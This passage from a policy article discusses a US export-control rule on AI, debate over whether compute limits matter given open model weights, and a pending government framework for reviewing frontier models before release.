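BIS used its powers under ECRA to issue the rule without first asking for comments. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. This process is more open than the one in June, when Anthropic received a private letter, but the affected businesses still had to start complying before they could object.

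Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on its goal. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that computing power is now the deciding factor because American and Chinese models are approaching parity. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but cannot determine who leads in AI, since open weights let developers everywhere build on each other's work. Both claims can be true, because a chip shortage can delay a Chinese laboratory that is trying to build the best model in the world while thousands of other developers keep adapting existing models.

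If the rule does delay Chinese laboratories, small American companies and researchers who rely on free Chinese weights will get fewer new models, or weaker ones. American developers could fill the gap by publishing their own weights, but the companies with the best models have so far kept theirs private.

### The American review of new models

The other point of control is before a model is released. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June, it said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", as quoted by Mayer Brown. President Trump's executive order set a 1 August deadline for the framework for voluntary reviews, but according to Conner the administration had still not published it in October.

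OpenAI has since released stronger models to the public, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so the limits on GPT-5.6 did not become a lasting ban on frontier releases. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell what test result would lead officials to request a delay, or how a company could challenge the request.

A review before release matters most when a developer intends to publish the weights, since a closed model can be withdrawn later, as Fable 5 was. But a delay would keep the model from Americans as well as foreigners, including the security teams that want it for defence. It would not affect Moonshot or Z.ai, which can publish a comparable model once they have trained it and filed with their own government.
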